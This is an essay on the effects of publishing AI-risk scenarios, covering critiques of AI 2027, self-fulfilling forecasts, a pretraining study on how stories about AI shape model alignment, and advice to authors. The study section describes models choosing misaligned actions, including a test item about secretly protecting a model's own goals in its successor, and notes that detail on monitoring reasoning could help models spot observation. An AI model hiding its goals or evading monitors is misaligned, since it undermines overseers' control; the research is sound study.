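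Henry Farrell, a political scientist, raises an objection that does apply to such authors. In Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, he says that we normally think of the past as fixed and the future as open, but that much writing about superintelligence reverses this. The author assumes a definite future, in which either the machines master us or we master them, and then treats present events as important only if they make one of those outcomes more likely. Farrell calls AI 2027 a fine example of the genre.

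Suppose a city is deciding whether employers may use AI to monitor warehouse staff. Someone who reads the present in this way will conclude that the rule wouldn't affect the race to superintelligence and lose interest, even though the workers would still have to live with the result. Giving the story a second ending doesn't help, because both endings come from the same turning point.

Farrell thinks thought experiments are useful for reasoning about unknowns, but calls them "moderately disciplined guesswork". He worries that important policymakers treat one family of them as settled, which drives out other ways of thinking. He wants people to write about a greater variety of futures, and invited readers to enter a competition he was helping to judge, for short fiction about democratic futures. Sets such as *AI Scenarios 2030*, in which progress slows in some stories and speeds up in others,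 partly provide that variety.

### Writing to change the outcome

Authors can reply that they describe a bad future to prevent it. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo discussed scenarios as a method of advocacy as well as truth-seeking. Sun would also like to see more pluralistic visions of the future. AI 2040, by Kokotajlo's group, recommends a scenario in which governments choose to slow down. It gives something like its plan only a 5–20% chance of happening.

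This is a good answer to the charge that scenarios always teach people to give up, but it depends on readers reacting as the author hopes. After reading about the theft and the narrow American lead in AI 2027, one person may conclude that the two countries need an agreement, and another that America must move faster and guard its secrets better.

An invented calculation shows how much the reaction matters. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 40% if nobody publishes anything, and the author publishes a probability *s*. If readers respond with precautions, the real probability might become 0.4 − 0.5*s*. Publishing 40% would then reduce it to 20%, which makes the published figure wrong. The only figure that stays correct after people have read it is the solution of

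*s* = 0.4 − 0.5*s*,

which is about 27%. If readers respond by racing, the real probability might instead become 0.4 + 0.5*s*. Publishing 40% would then raise it to 60%, and the only figure that stays correct is 80%. The author usually has no idea which of these is closer to the truth. It is safer to say what the 40% assumes about other people's behaviour, and to find out before publication how different readers are likely to react.

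### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes many stories about hostile machines. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such stories might behave like the machines in them. A model told that it is an AI assistant has to predict what an AI assistant would do next, and much of its training text about AI describes AI going wrong.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what they read about AI:

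1. The first received ordinary text.
2. For the second, software removed most documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the total.
3. The third received ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems behave badly, about 1% of its data.
4. The fourth received ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AI systems face serious choices and behave well.

The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. Another model had written the questions from texts about AI safety. One question, based on a passage in AI 2027, asks the model whether it would design its successor to follow the developers' goals or to secretly protect its own. The third and fourth models had each been trained on thousands of documents about situations similar to those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles. The researchers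 had produced no such documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were drawn from textbooks.

| What the model read | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

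Stories of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over. A model answering at random would give misaligned answers half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may partly mean that the model lost a slight preference for the better action. The second row is harder to interpret, because the filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI along with the hostile stories.

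Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to turn them into assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first gave misaligned answers 34% of the time and the fourth 9%. The third now did better than the first, even though it had been trained on more text about AI behaving badly. The researchers suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training. In some other versions of the experiment, where the bad examples came only towards the end of a model's initial training, the harmful effect lasted.

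These models were far weaker than the leading ones, and the tests measured what they said they would choose, not what they would do over a long task. Training was also too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance. And they changed the amount of a whole genre of writing, not a single story. The five billion tokens they added to a model's main training data correspond to about 125,000 scenarios of 30,000 words, at roughly 40,000 tokens each. One more story is therefore unlikely to make a measurable difference, even if the whole genre does. AI companies can also address the problem much more easily than authors can, because they choose the training data and can add examples of good behaviour.

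### Before publishing

The author should first ask whether the scenario needs to be public. Someone who wrote it to test a plan may only have to show it to the planners. Publishing attracts outside critics, like those who found an error in the AI 2027 timeline model, but also investors, campaigners and journalists the author never had in mind.

If the answer is yes, the author can try the story on a few hundred people. Suppose 200 read it and another 200 read something unrelated. Both groups divide 100 points among present and future problems, estimate how likely the main event is, and say whether anyone could prevent it. Dividing a fixed number of points tests for distraction better than separate ratings do, because giving more to one problem means giving less to another. If people's answers for a given problem have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference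 between the groups is

20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points,

so the author should ignore differences smaller than about four. If readers think the event much more likely than the author does, or come away believing that nothing can be done, the text needs more work.

The author should also show the draft to a few people with different interests, such as a fund manager, an official who wants to beat China, and someone who represents warehouse workers. Each can write a headline for it and say what they would do next. If the official's answer is "build it faster", the author can add a scene showing where this leads, or make it clearer where someone could have chosen differently.

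Authors should take particular care when naming real companies. If an invented company would work just as well, they should use one. Authors who keep the real names should say whether they or their employers would profit from a fall in those companies' share prices.

A story that tests a plan has to show how the plan could fail, so removing every hostile machine for the sake of future training data makes little sense. But Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussion of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help models work out when someone is watching them. An author can usually leave such details out of the public version without affecting the plot.

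Before publishing a scenario, the author should write down which decisions it is meant to influence and what the people making those decisions currently intend to do. A year later, the author can compare those intentions with what they did and ask them what they would have done without the scenario. If an official can produce an earlier draft of a policy and point to what changed after reading the scenario, that is much better evidence of influence than high website traffic.
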